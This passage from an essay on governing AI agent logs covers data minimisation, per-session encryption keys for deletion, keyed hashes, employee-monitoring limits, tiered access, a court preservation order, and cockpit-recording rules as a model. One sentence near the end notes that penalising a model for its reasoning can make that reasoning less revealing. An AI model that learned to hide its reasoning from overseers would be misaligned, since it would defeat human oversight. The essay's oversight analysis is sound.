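A complete log of the overnight session contains the names and addresses of thousands of customers. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a firm to collect no more personal data than it needs for a stated purpose (data minimisation) and to delete the data when that purpose ends. *AI Logging under the EU AI Act*, from datenschutz notizen, describes the AI Act's six-month retention period as a "legal baseline" for retention schedules. The sales firm's agent is probably not high-risk, so the firm cannot rely on that baseline and has to justify its own period.

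The best time to minimise data is before the agent sees it. An agent that merges duplicate records needs names and postcodes but not purchase histories or dates of birth. If its account cannot read the columns it doesn't need, they will not appear in the log, and the log will still be a complete record of what the agent saw. Removing them only from the log would leave an investigator unable to tell what had influenced the agent.

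Deletion is harder when the log sits in write-once storage. The firm can encrypt each session's text with a separate key, keep the keys elsewhere, and destroy each key when its session's retention period ends. Nobody can then read the text, even though the file still exists. This works only if sessions do not share stored pieces, so the recorder should deduplicate text only within each session. This would still provide nearly all of the saving in the 200-step example.

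Hashes can reveal personal data. Someone who has the hash of a postcode can hash every postcode in the country and find the match in seconds. A keyed hash prevents this because nobody can calculate it without the secret key.

An agent log also records what employees do. The overnight log shows when the manager last typed, how long she watched, and how quickly she approved a request. Her employer could use it to measure her work, and if she expected that, she might approve requests faster or avoid the agent. Under the AI Act, an employer must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace. German law goes further and gives works councils a say over technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance.

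Despite these concerns, the log should record whether a person was present, because that determines who could have stopped the agent. The firm can record in the main log that the session's owner was connected and keep her name in the restricted store. It doesn't need to record every keystroke. It should also promise in writing not to use the log for performance reviews, and let someone outside management check who has searched the log.

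Even a recorder that removes known credentials will miss some, such as a password that a customer typed into a notes field. When anyone finds a password in the log that still works, the firm should change it at once, because someone may already have copied it. Credentials that expire after an hour reduce this risk.

### Who may open the log

Few people need the full text. The firm could set access like this:

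| Person | Access |
|---|---|
| Engineer on call | The entries behind an alert and the text around them |
| Routine auditor | Metadata, and proofs that nobody has changed the records |
| Incident investigator | Full text of the affected sessions, after two people approve |
| Affected customer | Their own data and an explanation of what the agent did with it |
| Regulator or court | Whatever the law entitles them to demand |

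Each time someone opens the text, the system should record who they were, what they read and why. Novak could use his GDPR right of access to request his own data from the merge record. His brother's details are in the same record, so the firm would have to remove anything whose disclosure would infringe the brother's rights. A Merkle proof covers the original record, so an auditor would have to check the proof before the firm redacted Novak's copy.

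Courts can override a firm's deletion schedule. In May 2025 a US magistrate judge, hearing The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI, ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including those users had asked it to delete. The order did not cover business customers with zero-retention agreements. OpenAI's duty to keep saving new conversations ended that September, but the court later ordered it to give the newspaper and other plaintiffs 20 million conversations with identifying details removed.

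Most of those users had nothing to do with the dispute. The case is the strongest practical argument for short retention, because a court cannot make a firm hand over text that it lawfully deleted before any dispute arose. But a firm that shortens its retention period once it expects a claim may be punished for destroying evidence. Firms should therefore set their retention schedules in advance, with reasons, and follow them.

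### Cockpit recordings as a model

US aviation law shows how investigators can use a sensitive recording without publishing it. After an accident, the NTSB cannot release cockpit audio to the public. It publishes the parts of the written transcript that it considers relevant, either at a public hearing or when it releases most of its other factual reports. In a lawsuit, a judge can let the parties hear the recording after reviewing it in private, if they could not otherwise have a fair trial. The judge can also forbid them to share it. The FAA does not use the recordings to fine pilots or take away their licences.

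Pilots accept a microphone that is always on partly because of these limits. A firm could treat its agent logs similarly by recording everything, giving investigators full access, publishing only what explains the incident, and not using the log to discipline staff. EU aviation law requires people to report safety events, but it protects them from punishment and requires identifying details to be removed. Drawing on this law, Pustozerova and colleagues suggest that AI incident reports could use broad categories instead of free text, since a detailed story can identify a company or a person even without names.

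One objection is that the NTSB is independent of the airline, but no comparable body holds agent logs. If the firm that ran the agent decides what is relevant, confidentiality may mainly protect the firm. For example, OpenAI's redactions to the July investigators' report prevented outsiders from checking one of its estimates.

Pilots know about the microphone, and their actions are usually the ones under investigation. An agent log, by contrast, mostly contains data about customers, who did not agree to be in it and may be the injured parties. Keeping the log from Novak to protect his own privacy would make no sense, so injured people need a stronger right of access than the public has.

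The FAA's rule against using cockpit audio in penalty cases carries over only partly to agent logs. An agent has no licence to revoke, but penalising a model for its reasoning can make that reasoning less revealing, so a developer has some reason to keep logs out of training. Regulators should still be able to use the logs to penalise the company, because they would have little other evidence of what its agents did overnight.

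The sales firm could answer the objection about independence by naming an outside investigator in its customer contracts. After a serious complaint, the investigator should be able to open the restricted store without the firm's permission, and should decide which parts to disclose.
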